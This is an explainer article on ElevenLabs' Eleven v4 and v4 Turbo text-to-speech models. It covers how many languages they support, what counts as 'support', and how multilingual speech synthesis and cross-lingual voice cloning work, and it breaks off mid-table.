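# Eleven v4's support for more than 90 languages

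## What did ElevenLabs release in autumn 2026?

On 28 September 2026, the voice software company ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo, two text-to-speech (TTS) models that turn written text into spoken audio. The company says each can produce speech in more than 90 languages. Eleven v4 is meant for recordings such as audiobooks, and v4 Turbo is a faster variant for live conversation.

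An organisation with customers in several countries will mostly use these models inside a voice agent, an AI system that holds spoken conversations, for example by phone, and can carry out tasks. TTS is only one part of such an agent, and the other parts must also handle the customer's language.

### One phone call, step by step

Suppose a customer in Kraków calls her electricity supplier and asks the voice agent, in Polish, why her March bill is so high. Speech recognition software turns her question into Polish text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the text along with the supplier's instructions, may fetch the bill from the supplier's database, and writes a reply in Polish. Text-to-speech (TTS) software then turns the reply into audio, which she hears over the phone.

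Engineers call this chain a cascaded agent, and it is not unique to ElevenLabs. *Voice agent overview*, a lesson on DeepLearning.AI, describes the same three components. In practice the steps overlap, because the TTS model can start voicing a reply before the language model finishes writing it.

Another component decides when the caller has finished speaking. This is difficult because a caller may go quiet before she has finished, for example while looking for her account number. *End to end architecture part 2*, another lesson on the same site, ranks this among the hardest problems in building a convincingly human agent. ElevenLabs uses a separate turn-taking model for it, which *ElevenAgents*, the documentation for the company's voice-agent product, lists as one of four core components.

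Each stage passes text to the next, so errors carry through to the answer, and a better voice doesn't correct them. If speech recognition mistakes March for May, the language model looks up the wrong bill, and the TTS model reads out the wrong answer in good Polish.

A plain transcript also loses the tone of voice, so an angry question and a calm one can look identical to the language model. ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* acknowledges this weakness and describes a partial remedy. The company's speech recognition passes information about the caller's emotion to the language model, which adds directions such as "reassuringly" to the text it sends to the text-to-speech model.

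The main alternative is a fused model, a single network that takes in audio and puts out audio. ElevenLabs argues that fused models keep more of the tone but are harder to check and repair. It sells the separate components, so it has a stake in that argument. Still, the point about checking seems right to me, because a transcript of the call lets the supplier see whether the agent misheard the month or misread the bill.

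### The company and its two models

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs in April 2022. Both knew Polish film dubbing, in which a single actor voiced every character in a monotone, according to Contrary Research. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, Staniszewski says the idea came in late 2021, when Dabkowski was about to watch a film with his girlfriend and they put it on in Polish because she spoke no English. The company's stated mission from the start was to make content available in every language.

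Phone calls and customer service have since become a large part of the business. Two days after the v4 launch, ElevenLabs (2026) announced a sale of employees' shares and put its own value at $22 billion, up from $9 million in 2022. It also reported that its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, and that large organisations bring in 55% of revenue. Its customers include Deutsche Telekom and the governments of Ukraine and Greece.

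The launch announcement, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), is mostly about expression. It describes a new architecture that infers tone and pacing from the text. Users can also direct a line by writing a tag such as "laughs" in square brackets or by describing the delivery in ordinary words. Staniszewski and Dabkowski also state that a voice recorded in one language can now speak any of the other supported languages fluently, with a native accent, and still sound like the same person.

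Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo support the same languages but are intended for different uses. ElevenLabs recommends v4 for narration and character voices. That model accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time, or about ten minutes of audio. The company recommends v4 Turbo for live agents, where even a one-second delay is awkward for a waiting caller.

ElevenLabs still recommends Multilingual v2, an older model that covers 29 languages, for the most stable results on long recordings. A publisher who wants a long audiobook in any other language cannot use that model.

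Webrazzi, a Turkish technology news site, reported the launch the next day in *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), which supports the company's launch date. Another release followed on 20 October. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents two ready-made voice agents, Mini and Max, and again gives the coverage as more than 90 languages. Each agent is a cascade that ElevenLabs has already tuned, so developers don't have to choose and match the components themselves.

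### What the New York Summit added

ElevenLabs held its New York Summit on 11 November, six weeks after the v4 launch. Two of the plans it presented there relate to speaking to customers in their own language.

According to *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), ElevenLabs will "in the coming months" help businesses fine-tune its voice models and certain open-source language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A business would bring data from its live deployments, choose a measure such as customer satisfaction, and work with ElevenLabs researchers to improve the model on that measure.

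Murphy's examples are about industry vocabulary, such as the terms used in finance and medicine. The same method could in principle adapt a voice to a regional accent or to local place names. But the data comes from calls that a business already handles, so a company with thousands of calls in Spanish and a few dozen in Catalan would have less data for Catalan, which probably needs the adaptation more.

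The other plan is Memory, a feature that will let an agent keep a record of a returning customer once it has confirmed who the customer is. Murphy gives the example of someone who prefers Spanish and can only talk after 5pm. The agent could open that customer's next call in Spanish, which would save them a little time if they would otherwise have to listen to an English greeting and ask to switch. Memory doesn't add languages to an agent, so this would work only if the business has set the agent up to speak Spanish.

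### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little usable recorded speech and text for training, however many people speak it. Text-to-speech models need this material because they learn pronunciation and rhythm from recordings, usually with matching transcripts.

Javanese, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia, more than Dutch or Swedish. But Indonesian schools, government offices and national broadcasters mostly use Indonesian, so most of the country's text and recorded speech is in Indonesian. Even people who speak Javanese at home all their lives may write almost everything in Indonesian.

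The order in which ElevenLabs added languages fits this picture. *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?*, an ElevenLabs help page from before v4, lists Indonesian among the 29 languages of Multilingual v2, along with Danish, Finnish and Slovak, which have only five or six million speakers each. Javanese, Hausa and Bengali are missing from that list, although Bengali has more than 200 million speakers. All three appear among the 74 languages listed for Eleven v3, the model before v4. ElevenLabs gives no reason for the order. Scarce data is only one possible explanation, since a company that followed its paying customers would also have added Danish before Javanese.

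### Three meanings of "supports"

When a company says it supports Javanese, it may mean that a model can produce Javanese speech (model support), that a product offers Javanese to its users (product support), or that Javanese speakers find the result good enough to use (speaker acceptance).

ElevenLabs said at launch that Eleven v4 supports more than 90 languages, meaning it can turn text in any of them into speech in the same language. Support alone doesn't guarantee that the speech is good. Staniszewski and Dabkowski also promise fluency and a native accent, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence from each language.

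You can't tell from a figure for a company's whole range of models whether one particular model can speak a given language. ElevenLabs (2026), introducing a new finance chief on 8 September, described its voice and audio models as supporting "over 90 languages", almost three weeks before it released v4. The most likely explanation is that the figure included speech recognition, which ElevenLabs also offers in more than 90 languages, though the company revised its speech recognition page in October and may have updated the number then.

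Product support depends on more than the model. Before v4, ElevenLabs' *Which languages can I use with ElevenAgents?* tied an agent's languages to the speech models available in the product. A business also had to turn them on. According to ElevenLabs' *Language*, a setup guide from the same period, a new agent starts in English only, and choosing "All" under additional languages adds up to 31. An agent can change language during a call, but according to ElevenLabs' *Language detection*, only to one the business has set up. A caller who starts speaking Javanese to an agent set up only for English and Indonesian won't get a Javanese reply through language detection, even if the TTS model supports Javanese.

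The ElevenAgents documentation gives two different language counts, offering voices "across 31 languages" in one place and speech in "70+ languages" in another. ElevenLabs has edited it since the v4 launch, as it mentions the Realtime models of 20 October. Both counts may still be out of date, since ElevenLabs announced v4 Turbo as available in ElevenAgents from the first day. A buyer who needs one of the newer languages should test it in the product before relying on either count or on the figure of more than 90 given for v4.

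The figures for how many people these languages reach are just as hard to compare. According to the older setup guide, its 31 languages reach about 90% of the world's population. In its September announcement, ElevenLabs says that more than 90 languages reach 5.5 billion native speakers, about two thirds of the world. The longer list seems to reach fewer people, presumably because the older figure includes people who speak one of the 31 languages as a second language. If so, much of the gain from the longer list goes to callers whom a company could already reach, but not in their first language. A Javanese speaker, for example, can usually manage a call in Indonesian, and whether she would prefer Javanese depends on how well the model speaks it.

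Japanese shows that supporting a language does not guarantee its speakers will accept how an agent talks. Multilingual v2 already covered Japanese, but on 16 November 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was buying Kotoba, a Japanese voice AI company, and explained how conversation in Japan differs. Vocabulary changes with the person addressed, speakers often avoid a direct "no", and a pause that might seem awkward elsewhere signals thought. An agent could pronounce every word correctly and still answer too soon or refuse a request too bluntly.

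The purchase also has an obvious commercial motive, since Japan is the world's fourth-largest economy. But ElevenLabs saw a reason to buy local expertise in Japanese even though the language already has abundant recordings and a rich market. Few of the languages further down the list are likely to get the same attention. Whether listeners accept a voice also depends on the task. A voice that is good enough to confirm a dental appointment may be quite wrong for a dispute over a bill, and only native speakers who hear it in that setting can judge.

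## Which languages do the v4 models speak, and which are new?

ElevenLabs lists 95 languages for its v4 text-to-speech models. These include all 74 languages listed for the previous model, Eleven v3, and 21 new ones.

The 95 languages come from ElevenLabs' product page *Text to Speech with high quality, human-like AI voices*, which already features v4. Its list, under a heading about "90+ languages", has 96 entries, but Mandarin appears twice, as "Chinese" and "Mandarin Chinese". The v3 list comes from BeyondWords, a service that turns written articles into audio using models from ElevenLabs and others.

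ElevenLabs doesn't label the longer list as v4's, but it very probably is, because v4 and v4 Turbo are the only speech models for which the company claims more than 74 languages. Still, someone seems to have updated the page piecemeal, since it gives "over 70 languages" in one place and 74 in the pricing table. Staniszewski, the chief executive, has written "~100", which is 95 rounded up.

### The 21 additions

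The speaker numbers here are rounded estimates of native speakers. For some languages, Fulah and Occitan especially, published estimates differ widely.

| Language | Main region | Script | Native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantonese | Southern China, Hong Kong, Macau | Chinese characters | about 80 million |
| Yoruba | Nigeria, Benin | Latin | about 45 million |
| Oriya (Odia) | Eastern India | Odia | about 37 million |
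| Amharic | Ethiopia | Ethiopic | about 35 million |
| Burmese | Myanmar | Burmese | about 33 million |
| Uzbek | Uzbekistan, Afghanistan | Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic | 30–35 million |
| Fulah (Fula, Fulani) | West Africa and the Sahel | Latin, Adlam, Arabic | 25–40 million |
| Igbo | Nigeria | Latin | about 30 million |
| Zulu | South Africa | Latin | about 13 million |
| Shona | Zimbabwe | Latin | about 10 million |
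| Tajik | Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Cyrillic | about 9 million |
| Central Kurdish (Sorani) | Iraq, Iran | Arabic | 5–8 million |
| Wolof | Senegal, Gambia | Latin | about 6 million |
| Ganda (Luganda) | Uganda | Latin | about 6 million |
| Mongolian | Mongolia, northern China | Cyrillic, traditional Mongolian | 5–6 million |
| Kamba | Kenya | Latin | 4–5 million |
| Lao | Laos | Lao | about 4 million |
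| Maltese | Malta | Latin | about 500,000 |
| Occitan | Southern France | Latin | 100,000–800,000 |
| Asturian | Northern Spain | Latin | 100,000–400,000 |
| Maori | New Zealand | Latin | about 200,000, including second-language speakers |

Together these languages have roughly 400 million speakers, or about 7% of the 5.5 billion that ElevenLabs gives for its full range of languages. Cantonese accounts for a fifth of the 400 million, and the eight largest languages together account for more than four fifths.

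Africa gains the most languages in v4. Excluding Arabic, v3 supported six African languages (Afrikaans, Chichewa, Hausa, Lingala, Somali and Swahili), and v4 supports fifteen. The additions include Igbo and Yoruba, which together with Hausa are Nigeria's three largest languages.

The list has some surprising gaps, including Albanian, Basque, Khmer and Sinhala. Khmer and Sinhala each have well over ten million speakers. Among Spain's languages, the list includes Asturian, which has no official status, but not Basque, which has more speakers and is an official language of the Basque Country. Among Ethiopia's, it includes Amharic but not Oromo, which has more native speakers. It also includes Zulu but not Xhosa, another South African language.

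ElevenLabs may have ended up with this odd mix because it picked languages for which it already had test material. All 95 languages on its list, including Asturian and Kamba, are in FLEURS, a public collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages that Google researchers built for testing speech software. Albanian, Basque and Sinhala are missing from both. ElevenLabs uses FLEURS to measure its own speech recognition, according to the release notes for its Scribe v3 recognition model.

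That is a guess based on the overlap, since ElevenLabs hasn't explained its choice. It also doesn't explain why Khmer, Oromo and Xhosa, which are in FLEURS, are missing from the list.

### From eight languages to 95

ElevenLabs got here in five steps, and the latest was not the largest.

| Model | First release | Languages | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual v1 | April 2023 | 8 | French, German, Hindi, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, alongside English |
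| Multilingual v2 | August 2023 | 28, later 29 | 20 at launch, among them Arabic, Chinese and Japanese; Russian later |
| Turbo v2.5 and Flash v2.5 | 2024 | 32 | Hungarian, Norwegian and Vietnamese |
| Eleven v3 | June 2025, as a test version | 74 | 42, among them Bengali, Persian and Swahili |
| Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo | September 2026 | 95 | the 21 in the table above |

ElevenLabs warned in *Introducing Eleven Multilingual v1* that the model sometimes read numbers, acronyms and foreign words in English. It might say "eleven" when reading "11" in a Spanish sentence, for example, so ElevenLabs advised users to spell numbers out. The company later scheduled the model for removal on 9 July 2026.

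The number of languages listed for a model can change after launch. ElevenLabs named 28 languages when it launched Multilingual v2, and the current list adds Russian, for a total of 29.

Turbo v2.5 was designed for speed and added only three languages. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Turbo v2.5* promised fast conversational speech for "nearly 80% of the world" with 32 languages. The setup guide for agents gave a figure of 90% with 31 languages. These percentages are hard to reconcile and are best read as marketing.

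Eleven v3 added 42 languages, twice as many as v4 added, and ElevenLabs moved it out of testing in February 2026. ElevenLabs' *Eleven v3* described its "70+ languages" as "Full coverage of high-demand global languages", which suggests the company saw little commercial demand for most of the languages v4 has since added. That claim is slightly odd given that v3 lacked Cantonese, but it is plausible for Kamba and Occitan, which v3 also lacked.

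Before the longer list appeared, "more than 90" meant at least 91 languages, so v4 had to add at least 17 to v3's 74 if it dropped none. The longer list raises that minimum to 21.

### How much voice agents gained

For voice agents, the size of the jump depends on which model an organisation was using before.

ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode*, a guide for people who build agents, describes the language support of v4 Turbo as "Expanded from ~32 languages in Flash models". v4 Turbo supports 63 more languages than Flash v2.5, nearly triple the number.

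Besides Flash, agents could already use a real-time version of v3, which ElevenLabs had promised when it launched v3 and released before v4. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* presented it as Eleven v3 Conversational, built on v3 and tuned for live dialogue. The company's sales page for the feature, *Introducing Expressive Mode*, advertised more than 70 languages. If v3 Conversational supported every language on v3's list, v4 Turbo adds 21 languages to those already available to agents, an increase of 28%.

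Salesforce's *Configure Voice Models in Agent Script* lists v3 Conversational as the default for most languages in Agentforce Voice, the company's voice-agent product. A Salesforce customer comparing v4 Turbo with that default would therefore see the smaller gain.

The change is largest for developers who use the default speech model. When v4 arrived, ElevenLabs switched the default for agents from Flash v2, which supports only English, to v4 Turbo. Existing agents presumably keep their original model until someone changes the setting, so an agent on Flash v2.5 probably won't gain Yoruba automatically.

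The older models also still serve as backups. If v3 Conversational fails during a call, the agent tries v4 Turbo, then v4, and finally Flash. A call in Spanish can use all of them. Flash v2.5 doesn't support Bengali or Swahili, which are on the v3 and v4 lists, so calls in those languages can't use the last backup. This should rarely matter, since several models would have to fail at once, but a single language count for the whole product doesn't show the difference.

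### Dialects

Arabic has a single entry on the list, which may be the least informative for a buyer. Arabic speakers share a formal standard language for news, official letters and most writing, but they talk in regional varieties. A Moroccan and an Iraqi speaking as they would at home may struggle to understand each other. When ElevenLabs launched Multilingual v2, it called its version "Classic Arabic". Later lists just have "Arabic", without specifying whether the models now also support Egyptian or Gulf speech.

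Even if the language model writes its replies in Egyptian dialect, the speech model may mispronounce them. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so the speech model must supply them, and the right ones often differ between formal Arabic and the dialect. A company in Cairo would need Egyptian listeners to hear the agent read its actual replies.

Portuguese also has a single entry, although pronunciation and everyday vocabulary differ between Lisbon and São Paulo. The native accent that Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise could be European or Brazilian, and a customer in Brazil will notice if she gets the European one.

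ElevenLabs publishes a separate list of 33 accents. More than a third are accents of English, from Cockney to Texas. The list includes "Portuguese" but not "Brazilian", and no entry names an Arab country or region. It probably describes the ready-made voices rather than every accent the model can produce, since users can also clone a voice or describe the accent they want. BeyondWords warns its customers that voices generated from a description vary in quality for highly specific regional accents, and recommends cloning a local speaker's voice instead.

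The v4 list improves on v3's coverage of Chinese by adding Cantonese to Mandarin. Both use Chinese characters, and much formal Chinese writing can be read aloud in either, so the text alone may not be enough to determine which one the caller should hear. A developer in Hong Kong should therefore check that the agent reliably chooses Cantonese.

The total also depends on how ElevenLabs distinguishes languages from dialects. It counts Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as three languages, although their speakers understand one another easily. It counts Persian and Tajik as two, although many linguists treat Tajik as a variety of Persian. Merging each group into one language would reduce the total from 95 to 92, and then splitting Arabic into five regional groups would raise it to 96. Neither change would affect what the models can say, so totals are a poor way to compare suppliers.

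### Scripts and names

Several languages on the list have more than one writing system. People in Uzbekistan write Uzbek in both Latin and Cyrillic, and Uzbek speakers in Afghanistan use Arabic script. Mongolians write in Cyrillic, while many Mongolian speakers in China use the traditional vertical script. Among the languages v3 already supported, Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and Punjabi is written in different scripts in India and Pakistan.

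ElevenLabs doesn't state which scripts its models accept for each language. Uzbek, for example, is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a model has to learn to read both spellings of a word even though they sound the same. If a bank in Tashkent keeps older customers' names in Cyrillic and its voice agent's language model writes everything else in Latin letters, the speech model has to read both, sometimes in the same sentence.

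ElevenLabs has had a problem of this kind with its identity check, which asks speakers to read a text aloud before the company will clone some voices. A recent fix listed in its release notes made the check accept Serbian readings in Latin or mixed script. The fault was in the check, not the speech model, but it shows that a product can list Serbian as supported and still mishandle one of its alphabets.

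Some languages can also be easy to miss on the list because ElevenLabs uses older or less common names for them. Kyrgyz is listed as "Kirghiz", Odia as "Oriya", and Luganda as "Ganda".

### Products with shorter lists

A product can offer far fewer languages than the model it uses. Storyblocks, which sells stock video and audio, lets users generate voiceovers with either v3 or Multilingual v2. Before the v4 launch, Storyblocks' *What languages do you support with AI Voiceover?* listed the same 29 languages for both. That is the full list for Multilingual v2, but it leaves out 45 of v3's languages, including Bengali.

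BeyondWords, by contrast, offers all 74 of v3's languages, so the restriction didn't come from the model. Storyblocks gives no reason for its shorter list. A supplier may want to check voices in each language before offering it, or may have added v3 to an existing product without updating the language menu.

ElevenLabs limits its own products in the same way. ElevenLabs' *What languages does ElevenReader support?* listed 32 languages for the company's app that reads books and articles aloud, the same 32 as Flash v2.5. Authors could publish through the app in only six languages: English, French, German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Both lists date from before v4 and may have grown since.

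## How can one model and one voice speak so many languages?

ElevenLabs has published little about how v4 works. Staniszewski and Dabkowski mention an "entirely new architecture" and a new method for capturing speakers' identities, but explain neither. The company doesn't seem to have released a technical report, so outsiders don't know how much speech it trained v4 on or how it divided the training among 95 languages.

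Other developers have been more open about how their systems work. These systems have a lot in common, so they are a reasonable guide to how a model like v4 could work, though v4 may differ from them in any detail. *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of several such systems, including the one it introduces. The last column divides the hours by the number of languages.

| System | Developer | Languages | Hours of training speech | Average hours per language |
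| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba's Qwen team | 10 | over 5 million | over 500,000 |
| Fish Audio S2 | Fish Audio | 80 | over 10 million | over 125,000 |
| X-Voice | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | 30 | 420,000 | 14,000 |
| OmniVoice | Xiaomi | over 600 | 581,000 | under 1,000 |

OmniVoice covers about 60 times as many languages as Qwen3-TTS but was trained on roughly a ninth as much speech. Within each system, the amount of speech per language also varies widely, since English may have tens of thousands of hours and a small language fewer than ten.

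### From text to sound

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent has to tell its customer in Kraków "Rachunek za marzec wynosi 240 złotych" (the bill for March is 240 zloty). The TTS model first has to split this text into units a neural network can process, and developers can choose from several kinds.

The simplest unit is the character. Another is the byte, the unit in which computers store text. Combinations of the 256 possible bytes can represent any script, so a developer can add Amharic without adding new symbols. But byte sequences are longer than character sequences (the Polish "ł" takes two bytes and an Amharic letter three), and a byte doesn't indicate how anything sounds.

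Many recent systems use the same units as a language model, which are words or pieces of words. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both describe systems of this kind. OmniVoice covers more than 600 languages, and with these units it does not need separate pronunciation and text normalisation software for each one. The model must instead learn from recordings that a Polish speaker reads "240" as "dwieście czterdzieści".

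X-Voice takes the opposite approach and converts most text into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each speech sound. Polish writes the same sound as "rz" in "marzec" and as "ż" in "żona" (wife), and IPA uses one symbol for both. The model then doesn't have to learn Polish spelling, but it depends on other software to convert the text correctly. Xu and colleagues found that their main conversion tool worked poorly for some Asian languages, so they used specialised tools for Thai, Japanese and Korean, and pinyin, the standard romanisation, for Mandarin.

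It isn't known which of these units v4 uses. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say v4 follows IPA more reliably than earlier models when a user types it in to fix a pronunciation. A developer could write "Kraków" as /ˈkrakuf/, for example, to stop an English-speaking agent from rhyming it with "cow". But v4 may still read ordinary spelling the rest of the time, as OmniVoice normally does. Zhu and colleagues randomly replaced some words with phonetic spellings while training OmniVoice so that users could override a pronunciation. They did this only for Chinese and English, so a phonetic override that works in one language may not work in another.

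The model then predicts the sound. A typical digital recording has 24,000 or more measurements per second, far too many for a language model to predict one at a time, so developers train a separate network, called a codec, to compress speech into a much shorter sequence of numbers and turn those numbers back into speech.

In the faster version of Qwen3-TTS, the codec divides each second into 12.5 frames of 80 milliseconds and describes each frame with 16 numbers, for a total of 200 numbers a second. The first number in a frame mainly captures what the speaker is saying. The other 15 add detail about the voice and the sound, each reducing the error left by the ones before it. If the sentence about the March bill takes three seconds, the model predicts about 600 numbers.

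Qwen3-TTS predicts the 16 numbers in each frame of audio in order. Its main network uses the text and the audio so far to predict the first number, then a smaller module predicts the other 15. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, in which one part of the model handles the order of sounds over time and another handles acoustic detail.

OmniVoice instead starts with the whole sentence blank and fills it in over 32 rounds, tending to begin with the numbers it can predict most confidently. Zhu and colleagues started its training from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model already trained on text in many languages. In a test on English recordings, this gave a word error rate (the share of words that speech recognition software gets wrong) of 1.57%, against 2.52% for the best version that started from random values. Written text is much easier to collect than recorded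 speech, so starting from a text model could help a lot with languages that have few recordings. However, the test covered only English and Chinese.

Finally, a decoder turns the predicted numbers into a waveform that a phone or loudspeaker can play. The fast Qwen3-TTS decoder uses only past frames, so it can start before the model has finished the sentence. With their smaller model, Hu and colleagues measured 97 milliseconds to the first packet of audio for one request at a time and 299 milliseconds for six requests at once. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), which supports 32 languages, adds a step called flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random noise into speech.

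None of these stages needs a separate network for each language. The codec compresses sound and can handle both Polish and Yoruba, so the model mostly has to learn how a new language's text relates to its sounds.

### What languages can share

Languages overlap a lot. Most have an "m", an "a" and a way of raising the voice for a question, and a model that has learned these from English doesn't need to learn them again for Luganda. Closely related languages also share words, grammar and rhythm, so Spanish recordings should help a model with Asturian, as should Catalan and French recordings with Occitan.

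How much a model can apply from one language to another depends partly on the units used to represent text. Persian and Tajik share much of their vocabulary, but the same word looks completely different in ordinary spelling because only Tajik uses Cyrillic. The two versions look similar in IPA, so what the model learned from Persian applies more directly to Tajik.

The best evidence that sharing works comes from OmniVoice. For many languages with less than ten hours of training speech, about the length of one audiobook, transcripts of its output have a character error rate below 5%. A model probably couldn't learn to speak a language this clearly from so little speech without help from other languages. But Zhu and colleagues tested their design choices only on Chinese and English data, so their results don't show how much of the help came from related languages and how much came from the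 language model they started with. A correct transcript also doesn't mean that native speakers would like the accent.

Sharing across languages can also cause pronunciation errors. The letter "x" stands for a click in Zulu, a "sh" sound in Maltese and usually "ks" in English. A model that reads ordinary spelling has to work out the language before it can pronounce the letter, which is difficult when the text is only a name or a short reply. A model also has few languages besides Zulu from which to learn the click.

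Tone causes a different problem. In Yoruba, only pitch distinguishes "ọkọ" (husband), "ọkọ́" (hoe) and "ọkọ̀" (vehicle). Training on Spanish or German doesn't teach a model to use pitch this way. People also often leave out the tone marks when they type, so the model has to infer the word from context. Phonetic input helps only if the conversion software gets the tone right.

Stress raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The Greek words "πότε" (when) and "ποτέ" (never) differ only in which syllable is stressed. Xu and colleagues therefore added separate marks for stress, length and tone to their phonetic symbols. This lets the model share the basic sounds between languages and still learn how each language uses them.

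The same IPA symbol can stand for slightly different sounds in different languages. A Spanish "t" is made with the tongue against the teeth and an English one slightly further back, but a broad transcription uses the same symbol for both. To handle this, Xu and colleagues gave the model a language label in two places, one attached to the text and one that guides the whole process of generating the sound. They then removed the labels to measure their effect. The figures are word error rates for cloning a voice from one language into another.

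| Labels | Chinese voice, English speech | English voice, Chinese speech | Chinese voice, Italian speech | Italian voice, Chinese speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11% | 6.03% | 6.65% | 7.37% |
| On the text only | 1.06% | 6.05% | 5.89% | 6.85% |
| In both places | 0.90% | 1.87% | 3.44% | 2.93% |

Labels on the text alone hardly helped. With both, errors fell by more than half in two of the four pairs and by nearly half in a third. When the voice and the text were in the same language, the average error fell only from 5.46% to 4.94%, so the labels mattered most when the model had to use a voice in a language other than its own.

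### Balancing 50,000 hours against 50

A developer also has to decide how often the model practises each language. If it draws training samples in proportion to the recordings available, it will rarely see the small languages. The usual solution is to choose language *i* with probability

p_i = n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a

where n_i is the number of hours in language *i*, the sum runs over all the languages, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. At *a* = 1 each language gets its natural share. At *a* = 0 they all get the same share, however little data some of them have.

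Suppose a model has two languages, one with 50,000 hours of recordings and one with 50. At *a* = 0.5, the formula uses the square roots of those hours, about 223.6 and 7.07. The smaller language gets 7.07 / (223.6 + 7.07), or 3.1% of the samples, which is 31 times its natural share.

The model gets the extra practice by repeating the same 50 hours of recordings. The table shows how many times it goes through each language's recordings if it trains on 50,050 hours of samples in total, which is enough for one pass through all the recordings at *a* = 1.

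| *a* | Small language's share of samples | Passes through its 50 hours | Passes through the other 50,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 4 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 50% | about 500 | 0.5 |

The large language loses little until *a* gets close to zero. The main harm is to the small one. If its 50 hours come from six people reading the news, then 112 passes give the model a lot of practice with those voices and stories, but none with other speakers. It may memorise them and then do badly with a different voice or an ordinary sentence about a phone bill. Xu and colleagues were similarly worried about duplicates in their data, and removed any utterance that appeared more than 20 times.

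Zhu and colleagues chose a mild setting for OmniVoice to protect the large languages while still giving the model enough practice in the small ones. They repeat each small language's recordings a fixed number of times, using a rule nearly equivalent to *a* = 0.8. They would use the 50 hours in the example above four times, and if a language had only five hours, they would use them six times. OmniVoice's low error rates in languages with under ten hours suggest that a model can work well without heavy repetition, at least if it can learn enough from other languages.

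Repetition can't add a missing sound, speaker or dialect, so developers also look for more material. Zhu and colleagues combined 50 open datasets, many of them not made for TTS, and cleaned up noisy recordings with restoration software. Xu and colleagues had an early version of X-Voice generate about 10,500 hours of speech. They used this speech only as examples of the voice to copy. The speech the model had to reproduce came from real recordings, so that it wouldn't learn the early version's mistakes.

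### How a voice brings its accent along

Voice cloning makes a model speak in a particular person's voice, using a recording of them. Webrazzi reported that v4 needs only a 10-second recording, as did Rakt (2026) in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes pour cloner votre voix*. The figure presumably comes from ElevenLabs. Hu and colleagues advertise cloning from three seconds for Qwen3-TTS, so 10 seconds isn't unusually short.

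There are two common ways to copy a voice from a recording. A network called a speaker encoder can reduce the recording to a list of numbers that describes the voice, which the TTS model then uses for every sentence. *MiniMax-Speech* trains its encoder together with the rest of the model. Alternatively, the developer can give the model the recording and its transcript and have it continue in the same voice. Qwen3-TTS offers both, and Hu and colleagues report that the second method preserves the speaker's rhythm better.

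Preserving more of the recording helps when the new speech is in the same language, but it can be a problem across languages, because the model also preserves the rhythm and pronunciation of Polish. Xu and colleagues saw a hint of this when they retrained X-Voice to work without a transcript of the recording. The retrained model tended to sound somewhat less like the speaker, which they attribute to more standard pronunciation, especially for people with an accent.

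A model can pick up how high and how rough a voice is from ten seconds of Polish, but not how the speaker would say the English "th", because Polish doesn't have that sound. The model has to fill it in from other speakers, and the result may be a native English speaker's "th" or a Polish learner's.

ElevenLabs seems to have changed its mind about whether a voice should keep its original accent when it speaks another language. When it launched Multilingual v2 in 2023, it promised that a voice would keep its characteristics in every language, "including their original accent". A Polish manager's cloned voice would speak English with a Polish accent. With v4, the voice should have a native accent instead. Staniszewski and Dabkowski add that it "no longer drifts back toward its source accent" as it speaks, which suggests that voices in earlier models did.

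Keeping a speaker's accent in another language can be the right choice, and so can removing it. A well-known presenter's accent may be part of what the audience recognises, while an energy company's customers in Spain probably just want clear Spanish. Keeping the accent is much easier, since a model tends to do it anyway.

In *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech*, a study from Netflix, Li, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this. One is that most people in a training set speak only one language, so a particular voice always comes with a particular accent. To learn to separate the two, a model would ideally have recordings of the same people speaking several languages like natives, and these are scarce and expensive.

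The other reason is that many models are trained to fill in a missing stretch of a recording, using the text and the audio around the gap. The surrounding audio always comes from the same person speaking the same language, so copying its pronunciation helps the model fill the gap. When a user later gives the model a Spanish recording and an English text, it still copies the pronunciation, and the English comes out with a Spanish accent.

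This causes accent drift, in which a cloned voice slides back towards its original accent while speaking another language. Researchers more often call the problem accent leakage, a term that also covers voices that have the accent from the first word. The accent can get stronger during a long passage, probably in part because many models base what comes next on their own recent output, so a slightly foreign vowel in one sentence makes another more likely in the next.

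### Taking the accent out

Li and colleagues changed the training task for a model based on F5-TTS, an open TTS system. They joined English and Spanish recordings end to end and trained the model to fill in missing English next to Spanish, or the reverse, so copying the neighbouring accent no longer worked. Because the two recordings came from different people, the researchers didn't need bilingual speakers.

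Twenty native English speakers rated the results from 0 (no foreign accent) to 5 (very strong) and marked clips in which the voice had noticeably changed. The test included French and Portuguese voices, although the retraining had used only English and Spanish.

| Version | Accent, Spanish voices | Accent, French and Portuguese voices | Voice changed, French and Portuguese | Same voice with almost no accent, French and Portuguese |
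| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
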